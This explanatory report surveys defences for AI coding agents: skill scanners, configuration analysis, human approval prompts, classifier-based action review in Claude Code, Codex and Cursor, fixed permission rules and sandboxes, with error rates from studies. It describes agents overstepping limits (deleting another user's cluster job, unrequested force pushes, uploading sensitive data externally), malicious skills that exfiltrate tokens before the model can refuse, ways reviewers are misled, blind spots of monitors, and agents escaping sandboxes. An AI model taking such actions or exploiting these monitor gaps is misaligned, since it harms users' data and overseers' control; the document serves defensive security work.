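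The scanner processes 142 instruction files a second. The researchers ran it on 138,133 real skills and read the highest-scoring ones. Most were legitimate security tools, which have to contain dangerous-looking commands.

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) compared existing scanners with their own system on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. In their system, a group of language models led by Qwen3.5 122B examines the skill's text, the findings of pattern rules, and the record of a trial run in a sandbox. They also tested the system with some of this evidence removed.

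| What judged the skill | Malicious skills found, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor, Microsoft's pattern rules | 26 | 17 |
| YARA pattern rules | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, default settings | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small model, Qwen3:8B | 68 | 40 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' models, text only | 54 | 21 |
| The same models, with static findings | 28 | 3 |
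| The same models, with a trial run | 63 | 5 |
| The same models, with both | 68 | 5 |

The trial run made the largest difference. With only static findings, the models became so reluctant to call anything malicious that they missed 52 of the 80 skills. The same findings helped once the models could compare them with a trial run. Adding a model to Cisco's scanner made it worse on both measures, but that model was far smaller than the ones leading the new system, so the comparison doesn't show which design is better. Each skill also had only one trial run, and many of the skills labelled harmless had not been independently checked.

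Another test points the same way on scanning alone. In *AgentTrap* (2026), the best outside static scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks.

The full system is slow. With both kinds of evidence, the models took a median of 109 seconds per skill, on top of the static scan and a trial run of up to 300 seconds. This delay is practical when a company approves a skill once, but not for every script an agent writes and runs.

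Its 93% precision would also drop sharply in a real registry. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed, then among 100,000 skills the system would find 136 of the 160 malicious ones and flag about 8,300 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. The true share is probably higher, because Liu and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound, but most flags would still be false alarms.

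### Static findings against trial runs

Liu and colleagues found their 157 cases in three steps, which show what each method misses. Pattern rules flagged 4,287 skills, with a language model helping to check the written instructions. The researchers then ran each skill several times in a container with fake credentials and a 60-second limit. They saw suspicious behavior in 762 cases, and two reviewers confirmed 157 of these as malicious.

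The trial runs left more than 96% of the static flags unconfirmed. When the researchers reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed skills, they found that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that the runs had not set off, and only 4.9% were legitimate security tools. Each run lasted a minute and could not show what a skill might do under other conditions, so an uneventful run does not clear a skill that the static rules flagged.

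A trial run also needs a baseline, because an agent may do odd things without any skill. *SkillSentry* (2026) runs the same task with and without the skill, from matching starting conditions. It counts an effect against the skill only if the skill caused it and it goes beyond the skill's advertised purpose. Findings from the skill's files help determine what to test in the runs, which seems a better use for them than counting alerts. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, harmless skills set off more alerts on average than malicious ones under both YARA and Microsoft's rules.

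### Can a dangerous action come too early?

An agent's configuration includes its standing instructions, tool descriptions, permissions and workflow. Each part may look harmless even when the combination allows something nobody intended. Barke and Murali propose inspecting the parts together, with the shop's refund agent again as the example.

One check covers the form of each tool call. The tool must exist, the required values must be present, and a refund may not exceed the order total. Another traces where the values come from. An order number, for example, must come from the customer or an earlier lookup and not be invented by the model. The most ambitious check, reachability, tests whether a high-impact action can become available before the evidence it requires.

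For a simplified refund agent, the analyser could describe each state by three facts: whether the order exists, whether the item has been returned, and whether the customer has confirmed. That gives eight states. The analyser starts with none of the facts established, adds every state that a permitted tool call could lead to, and repeats this until no new states appear. Then it checks whether the refund tool is available in any of the states it found where the item hasn't been returned. If so, the configuration permits a bad run, even if no agent has yet taken that path.

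The result depends on what the analyser accepts as a barrier. A harness that refuses the refund call until the warehouse has recorded the item makes an early refund impossible, but an instruction in the prompt to wait for the item doesn't, because the model may ignore or misread it. The analysis can also reveal missing tools. If the prompt tells the agent to issue refunds but no tool reports whether an item has arrived, the agent can't obtain that evidence.

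Barke and Murali offer this as a research proposal and report no measurements. The analysis should work best for agents with a few narrow tools. The export agent has a shell and network access, so an upload to a public site is reachable from its first step, and the analysis would show little else.

Simpler configuration checkers have been tested, and their precision depends heavily on whether they read every relevant file. *λ_A* (2026) tested a checker that looks for errors in agent configuration files. Its precision was 54% when it read only those files and 96% when it also read the Python code beside them. The rules were sound, but many definitions that seemed to be missing were in the code. A checker would likewise need to read the export script together with its settings file.

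### What inspection leaves open

Even a complete set of files can behave differently from one run to the next. A script may act only on a certain date, on a certain machine or when the data contains a certain value. An inspector that considers both sides of every condition can report the dormant code, but it can't determine whether the condition will ever hold. Conditional triggers made up 18.4% of the undocumented behaviours that Liu and colleagues found in malicious skills.

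Code that a program downloads later is harder to inspect, because the inspector has only its address. Downloading code this way was the most common technique in the malicious skills, with 159 of the 632 faults, and Chen and colleagues detected only 28% of their samples of it. But banning all such downloads would also block many honest installers. Truong-Le and colleagues wrongly flagged five harmless skills, one of them partly because its documented setup downloads and runs a script from the vendor. A team that needs such a script can download it first, inspect it, store its hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), and run only a copy whose hash matches.

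A hash protects only the material it covers. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), Codex hashes the definition of each hook (a command that the harness runs automatically at a set event) and won't run a hook with a new or changed definition until the user has reviewed it. The hash doesn't cover the scripts that the hook calls, so they can change without triggering another review. Scans have similar gaps. In *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), all 48 analyses by the skill scanner SkillSpector covered only part of their packages, so a clean result is worth little until the team knows which files the scanner checked.

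Users of a remote tool may have nothing to inspect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that a user can read the code of a locally installed tool and fix its version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after approval. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory, and advises treating all others as untrusted and trying them on fake data first. A trial shows only how the tool behaved at the time, so later checks on its actions and results must still allow for changes.

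### Two cases of code that ran before any check

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer copied a repository to review a proposed change. The repository's project settings defined a hook. Claude Code read those settings as it started, before it displayed the question "Do you trust this folder?", so the hook ran.

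At that moment the user had not yet seen the question, and the model had received no text. An action check on the model's proposals would not have caught the command, because it came from a settings file. A monitor on the operating system could have recorded the new process, but only once it was running. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a flaw of this kind in versions before 1.0.111. Anthropic fixed it by waiting until the user has accepted the folder before reading and running project settings.

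Users can accept a project folder without inspecting its contents. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs showed that project configuration could start programs in both Codex and Claude Code after the user had accepted the folder but before the first prompt. It advises users to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

In the other case, Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) describes a skill that the researchers found in public circulation. It presented itself as a leaderboard for Claude Code users and sent the user's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site, to the leaderboard's server. The researchers redirected the upload to their own server and ran the skill with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The model read the instructions, identified the theft and refused.

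They then built a test version that used a documented feature of Claude Code. A skill may contain commands that the harness runs while it prepares the text, so the model receives their output instead of the commands. The model again rightly announced that it would not execute the skill, but the harness had already run the command that sent the token. A team also cannot rely on the model to recognise a malicious skill when it does read the skill in time. In later tests, Claude Opus 4.7 consistently ran a modified copy of the skill without identifying the theft.

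In both cases the commands were in files on the developer's machine before the agent started or loaded them. A separate program could have inspected them there if it had run before anyone opened the folder or used the skill. Administrators can also switch off commands in skills in the organisation-wide settings they manage, which is simpler.

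## Checking each action just before it runs

Code inspection can't find the upload at step 5 of the export repair, but a check just before the command runs can still stop it. It is hard to tell at that moment whether the engineer would want the command to run, and the obvious solution is to ask them.

### Asking the user

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reported earlier that year that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in August it put the figure at 97%.

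A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If one proposed action in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would accept 99.9% of them. Anthropic's figures for plans more strongly suggest inattention. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

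Approval prompts often give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

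Anthropic commissioned an experiment to measure how often people miss dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

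The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed level.

Anthropic published these results and sells the product that did best in this comparison. The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study measured attention more than judgement in doubtful cases. It compared only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure false alarms.

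People did better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve or deny each action stopped 59.6% of the actions that went too far. It probably helped that they had only 18 prompts to answer, each in plain language with the amount or recipient included, but the people and tasks also differed from Anthropic's.

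In a second group, a model allowed eight of the required actions and passed the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants stopped 53.9% of those seven. Sending doubtful actions to a person therefore didn't ensure that the person would stop the ones that went too far.

People who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the others was 67%, but the difference is too small to be reliable. The share who often did this was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for access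 to the internet and outside services (36%), the category that includes the export agent's upload.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports, and quickly approving a familiar command can be sensible. The survey also had no question about which commands people had approved in advance. Still, the results give no reason to expect that experienced, worried developers will read every prompt.

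### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in March, in which a second language model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic calls this model a classifier, because it sorts actions into allowed and blocked. Most actions never reach it. The March design works in four steps:

1. The harness compares the action with the user's own permission rules and with a built-in list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. Permitted actions run at once. Auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would permit any code at all, such as one allowing every command that starts with "python".
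2. If the action edits a file inside the project folder, it also runs without review. The user can examine the edit later and reverse it through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and edits elsewhere on the machine. In a fast stage, the classifier answers yes or no without any written reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
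4. If the fast stage flags the action, the same model receives the same material again and reasons before it answers. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way, up to a limit on repeated denials.

The classifier is instructed to judge an action by its real effect rather than the wording of the command. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should assess the script. It treats chained commands as one action. It then checks the action against a list of things to block, which had more than twenty entries in March, and a short list of exceptions. The blocked actions included destroying data, sending internal data outside, switching off logging and skipping reviews on shared systems.

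Finally, the classifier checks what the user wanted. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this because the job might have belonged to someone else.

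A team can adapt the lists to its own systems. By default, the March version trusted only the code repository the agent was working in, so a company's own file server counted as external until someone added it to the settings. Anthropic recommends starting with the default lists and adding trusted services first, because that removes the most common false alarms.

### Why the classifier doesn't read everything

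Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's prose and the results of the calls.

Anthropic leaves out the prose because the agent might argue for its action. It could write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a folder definitely belonged to it, and the classifier might accept this. Tool results are the main route for prompt injection, since they contain web pages, files and other material from strangers. Planted text can't redirect a classifier that never receives it. (A separate scan covers the tool results before the agent reads them.)

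Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. The classifier did worse on the test set of overeager actions when it also received the prose and the results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to judge and contains less of the agent's account of events. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions of any version, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

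The drawback of the chosen version is that the classifier doesn't see the results of the agent's actions, so it can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to stop job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it through a legitimate query or made it up. In the export repair, the classifier would see the two upload attempts but not that the server had refused them.

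### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the check on three samples. The error rates quoted earlier came from the first two, which were the 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its own employees and the 52 overeager actions that employees had either denied at the time or flagged afterwards. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

| Sample | Measure | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
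|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 810 of every 850 false alarms. But it can only overturn blocks, not add them, and some of the blocks it overturns were correct. Harmful actions that were flagged and then allowed at this stage make up roughly three-fifths of the misses on the real overeager actions and 39 of the 57 misses on the synthetic leaks.

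A miss rate of 17% means the classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample is also limited to actions that somebody noticed. The classifier might also miss overeager actions that are too subtle for the employee to notice, and the test couldn't show this.

Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off the prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews each action carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

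### Dangers recognised, consent misread

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. These actions included deletions and force pushes (commands that overwrite the shared history of a code project).

One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposes for a project). This can involve a force push, but the user hadn't mentioned one. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. The classifier found something that looked like approval but didn't check whether it covered the damage the new action could do. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to prevent this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

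I would expect this kind of error to be harder to remove than a failure to recognise dangerous commands.

The danger of a command is mostly clear from the command itself, but whether the user consented to it depends on how broadly they meant their request. A request can specify the goal but not the method, the target or how often the agent may repeat the action. The version that received only tool calls avoided having to interpret requests because it did not check for consent, but it then blocked work that people had asked for.

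Earlier approvals are also weak evidence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. They advise against treating it as permission for future actions. A classifier that counts past approvals as consent may be relying on prompts the user clicked through without reading.

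### What had changed by the autumn

By August 2026, Anthropic had made sending code or secrets to an outside destination a hard denial, which the classifier should never approve, whatever the user has written. A user who still wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Administrators can add other hard denials.

Users can still approve other blocked actions, but the standard for approval is now explicit. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers a single action. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions that it would otherwise allow. But it rereads the conversation each time to find these limits, so a limit can be lost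 when the harness condenses a long session. Anthropic advises writing a fixed rule if the limit has to hold.

The classifier also gets more information than it did in March. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. The check also considers whether a code push would go to a public, private or trusted destination, and the classifier receives the project's standing instructions. Its default model is now Sonnet 5, and the documented list of blocked actions has grown to more than 40 entries. When Anthropic's servers carry out the review, Claude Code denies an action if no verdict arrives.

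The 89% in the tester study is the clearest sign of how well the newer version works. But those planted commands were more blatant than the 52 real overeager actions, so comparing the two miss rates doesn't measure the improvement. Anthropic gave no new false-alarm rate in August, so it's impossible to say how much of any gain came from blocking more actions of every kind.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the tester study, this comparison uses actual work, but users had chosen their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs.

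### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex has a similar check called Auto-review, but it uses a different rule to decide what gets reviewed. The agent works inside a sandbox that limits where it can write files and, by default, blocks network access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent judges only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as a blocked network connection or an edit outside the permitted folders. Actions the sandbox already allows run without review.

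The reviewer also receives different input, which includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only lookups, but rarely does. So it could trace a job's name to the query that produced it, which Anthropic's classifier can't. This input also exposes it to persuasive prose and planted text. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and warns against treating it as a guarantee.

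In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer using GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. It correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. For prompt injection, it denied 99.3% of actions across three kinds of attack: running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. That rate fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, but they say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to deny. On the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, the reviewer caught 96.1% of runs, though a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any one of its actions.

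OpenAI tested its check on synthetic overeager actions, while Anthropic used real ones. Invented cases may be more clear-cut than those that arise in ordinary work, so the difference between 9.7% and 17% doesn't show that OpenAI's check is better. The April figures also don't cover the new Auto-review that OpenAI released around the start of August 2026.

The usability figure is the reviewer's 99.1% agreement with approvals that OpenAI's staff made in March. This implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% only if the staff were right to approve all of those requests. If they approved some without reading them, a few of the reviewer's denials may have been correct.

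When the reviewer denies an action, a Codex user can select that exact action and approve it for one retry. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. The user's approval gives the reviewer a much clearer record of consent than a phrase from earlier in the conversation.

Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes the code editor Cursor's own Auto-review. A small model reviews the actions that fixed lists and sandboxing leave undecided, and it can open files in the project before answering. This helps when a command just runs a script, because the danger depends on what the script contains.

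Gomes and McPeak tested the check on 6,122 labelled actions from their company's own sessions, along with synthetic dangerous cases. They also ran the same case repeatedly and took mixed results, such as six allows and four blocks, as a sign that the written policy was unclear. The check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. These figures measure how much the check disrupts users. Gomes and McPeak don't report how often it misses dangerous actions, so the remaining danger is unknown.

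### Fixed rules for tools and arguments

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, unlike a model, whose verdict can vary. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that many research proposals enforce permissions with fixed rules, while the five commercial agents it evaluated relied mainly on the user or on a model reviewer that the user could barely control.

The research system Progent generates rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. In AgentSpec, another research system, people write rules that combine a triggering event, a condition and a response. Such rules suit the payment assistant from earlier because its transfers have a definite recipient and amount. No wording in the conversation will change the result of a check.

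Shell commands are much harder to cover. Claude Code lets users require approval for commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, but Anthropic notes that the rule doesn't match if an option comes between the two words. Rules that permit commands can instead allow too much. Even a narrow rule may let a familiar script run with a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't think of. Teams can have auto mode send every shell command to the classifier regardless of such rules, but this adds delay.

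Claude Code checks each action against the fixed rules first, and an action they deny never reaches the classifier. Neither the user's messages nor the model's judgement can reverse that denial. The classifier's own lists are written in ordinary language, so even a hard denial in them works only if the model recognises that the action falls under it. A fixed rule is therefore the better way to block something that must never happen, if a rule can express it.

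Someone also has to write the rules and be willing to commit to them. In Yan's third group, each of the 35 participants set one rule in advance for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the run. They blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, a smaller share than in the group that approved every action separately. Of the 148 actions beyond the task that ran, participants had explicitly approved 133.

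Rules about consequences also depend on correct labels for the tools. In a separate test, Yan had a model label tools by what they do, then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

### The upload to a public site

The most important differences between the checks on the export agent's proposed upload are in their inputs. The verdicts in this table are inferred from the documented designs, not from test results.

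| Check | What it would receive | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer, asked each time | The command | Depends on attention, and on whether the address looks unfamiliar |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The request, the agent's edits and commands, and the proposed upload | Blocked |
| Codex's Auto-review, network closed | The same, plus the server's two refusals and the agent's explanation | Denied |
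| Codex's Auto-review, network already open | Nothing | The upload runs |
| A fixed list of permitted addresses | The destination, if the rule can find it in the command | Blocked |

Under auto mode, the upload goes to the classifier because it is neither a read-only action nor an edit to a project file. The engineer asked the agent to repair the nightly export and never mentioned a file-sharing site. That is enough to block the command, whatever the agent's reason for giving up on the internal server. The classifier still has to identify the report as sensitive. Since it doesn't receive the contents of files, it may have to infer this from the file's name and the database query in the agent's edits. A team can make that easier by listing in the settings where it keeps customer data.

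Suppose the engineer had added, "Make sure finance gets the report tonight." Sentences like this led to the March misses. It makes delivery urgent without approving a destination, and a classifier could easily read it as permission for the upload. Under the later rules, it shouldn't lift the block because it names neither the action nor the site, and the hard denial for data leaks should apply regardless.

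If the engineer had once allowed every command that begins with "curl", a common program for transferring data, that old permission rule could let the upload run without going through the classifier. The documentation says auto mode sets aside some broad permission rules, but it doesn't list this one.

The fourth row of the table matters because the engineer in the example gave the agent network access. If that means a Codex sandbox with an open network, the upload crosses no boundary, so Auto-review doesn't review it. If the sandbox instead allowed connections only to the database and the internal server, the agent would have to request approval for the upload, and Auto-review would probably deny it.

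## Running the code in a sandbox

If an action check wrongly approves the export agent's upload, the command runs, but the upload still fails if the sandbox allows connections only to the database and the internal server. The sandbox refuses any connection to an address that isn't on its list, regardless of what the file contains or what the engineer meant.

### What the boundary enforces

A sandbox for agents usually combines four kinds of limit. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a tool for Linux machines that has all of them:

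- File rules list the folders that code may read and the folders it may change.
- Network rules list the addresses it may contact, and sometimes the kinds of request it may send there.
- A system-call filter restricts what a program may ask of the operating system. Opening a file and starting another program are both system calls.
- Resource caps limit memory, processor time and the number of processes, so that a runaway script can't freeze the machine.

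Sandlock starts a new process, which applies the limits to itself and waits to run the command until a supervising process outside the sandbox is ready. The kernel then enforces the rules fixed in advance, such as which folders the command can access. The supervisor handles rules that depend on values known only while the command is running, such as the address a program tries to contact. It refuses anything it can't check safely.

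The limits also cover every script and program that a command launches, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a sandbox for Claude Code. This helps when people approve a setup script from a one-line prompt, because the limits apply to every line of the script.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private key it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access could alter the system to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

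Resource caps are harder to set. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents whose memory use peaked at 15.4 times the average. A memory cap near the average would interrupt ordinary work, while a cap near the peak would let a faulty script use far more memory than average before it was stopped.

### Limits instead of verdicts

The sandbox only has to deal with the address that the export script actually tries to contact, whereas an inspector reading the script had to consider every address that the settings file might contain. The sandbox works like Schneider's halting monitor, except that it can refuse a single step and let the program continue. It doesn't use earlier verdicts, so a wrong one doesn't weaken it.

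The same simplicity means a sandbox doesn't separate good actions from bad ones inside the boundary. It must let the export agent edit the script and query the database, so the agent could replace the script with a broken one, or delete the orders table if its database account permits that, without crossing any limit.

According to Anthropic's documentation, permission modes decide whether an action runs, and isolation limits what the action can reach once it runs. If a user switches off all permission prompts, Anthropic advises always running the session inside an isolation boundary. In auto mode, where a classifier still judges each action, it recommends a boundary as an additional defence for unattended runs.

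### Process sandboxes, gVisor and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine the enclosed code can access. A process sandbox runs the code on the host's own kernel and restricts the system calls it can make. Ordinary containers give a program its own files and view of the network, but they also share the host's kernel. According to gVisor's introduction to its security, every permitted system call still reaches the shared kernel, so a flaw in the part that handles the call could expose the whole machine. A strict filter reduces the danger, but an agent that may run almost any program needs a filter that permits many calls.

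gVisor is an open-source system that puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between a container and the host. It answers the container's system calls itself and makes only limited requests of the host's kernel. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both kernels, which share no code.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own complete kernel. A program called a hypervisor controls what passes between the virtual machine and the host. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but note that they take more memory and must boot a full operating system. A microVM is a stripped-down version that starts faster. Wang and Zheng, whose own tool is a process sandbox, still recommend a microVM when hostile programs from different customers share a machine.

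| Type | Separation from the host | Approximate start-up time | What an observer on the host can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Shares the host's kernel | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Each process, as with any other program |
| gVisor container | Second kernel in software | 200 ms | gVisor's own processes, plus a stream of system calls if someone sets it up |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Second kernel in a virtual machine | 100 ms | One virtual-machine process and whatever crosses its exits |

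The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who report about 300 milliseconds for an ordinary Docker container. They describe start-up tests only for Sandlock and Docker, so the other figures are rougher. Still, the microVM has a shorter listed start-up time than both kinds of container, which suggests that stronger isolation needn't mean a slower start.

No type of sandbox is escape-proof. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report of agents that escaped from several different sandboxes during training.

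### What isolation costs

Preparing the software inside a sandbox can take far longer than isolating it. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container whose files weren't yet on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack a layer with three Python packages. A sandbox restored from a saved copy of its memory, with one of these packages already loaded, was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

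Teams can't prepare every package in advance. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. If those packages have to be downloaded, the sandbox needs a route to a package server, and the agent gets code that nobody has inspected for this task.

Once the code is running, the slowdown depends on what the code does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no slowdown for pure computation, but extra time for system calls, file operations and network traffic. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of agents in healthcare, reports a gVisor overhead of 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20% to 40% on sequential file reads. The model in that deployment took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the overhead.

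Coding agents may be more sensitive to slowdowns because they spend more of their time building and testing software. *AgentCgroup* attributed 55% to 60% of their task time to operating-system-level work, though it covered only one agent framework and one benchmark. If all of that work took, say, 30% longer, the whole task would take about 17% longer. The increase under gVisor should be smaller, since pure computation doesn't slow down.

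Abdollahi and colleagues timed complete tasks in a more elaborate design, Airlock, which puts the agent in one virtual machine and the checks and logs in another. Hardware protections separate both from the host. They ran 12 tasks six times each with GPT-6.1 Sol, and compared Airlock with a setup that kept the agent and its checks in a single virtual machine. The local part of the work took 33% longer in Airlock, but the average task took only 7% longer (91.4 seconds against 85.7), because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Tamper-evident logging added another 4%, almost all of it from holding each new secure connection until a separate service had stored its record.

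These figures measure only the overhead added by the second virtual machine, and they come from a prototype on a development board. The number of steps also varied from run to run, and the disk-heavy tasks even finished 4% faster under Airlock, so small differences in total time mean little.

### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it isolates three products, each with a different kind of sandbox.

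The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and discards the files after the session. The agent can't access the user's computer, so Anthropic mainly has to protect its own systems and keep customers isolated from each other. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and can't use the user's own files.

Claude Code works on a developer's machine, where it needs real files and tools. Its process sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands may read files and may write inside the project folder, but the network is closed by default. A process outside the sandbox controls whether these limits apply to each command. This allows exceptions, but a careless approval can let a command run without the limits.

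The third product, Claude Cowork, does general office work on the user's desktop. Anthropic didn't expect Cowork users to judge shell commands, so it chose a boundary that doesn't rely on their approval. Code runs in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has selected. Passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option prevents one kind of permanent damage without anyone assessing a command.

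At first the whole agent ran inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and left code execution inside, so the agent can now help the user fix such a failure. It also moved locally installed tool services outside, partly because some of them need to work with other programs on the computer. Those services have the same access as any other software the user installs, so the agent can now act outside the virtual machine through them.

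After Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% in internal use. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, and the drop is partly by design, because Claude Code no longer prompts for actions that stay within the sandbox's limits. But an engineer who used to get 100 prompts would now get 16, most of them about something that leaves the sandbox. The testers' attention fell sharply after 50 prompts in Anthropic's later experiment, so fewer prompts should improve engineers' answers as well as save time.

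Many developers apparently still run coding agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey reported in *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) found that fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents sandboxed them. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal and university networks and treats the result as anecdotal.

### Dividing the work with inspection

Inspection can help the team decide which packages, skills and settings the agent may load into the sandbox, and what limits to set. The export script and its settings file show that the repair needs one database and one server, so the team can block access to everything else. The team can then use the action check mainly for requests for exceptions, while the sandbox boundary contains the effects of anything that both inspection and the action check misjudge.

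If Auto-review receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises teams to adjust the boundary first, for example by opening one scratch folder or permitting one exact test command. Broad permissions, like the "curl" rule in the export example, often remove the boundary that the reviewer is supposed to guard. When the reviewer denies an exception, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

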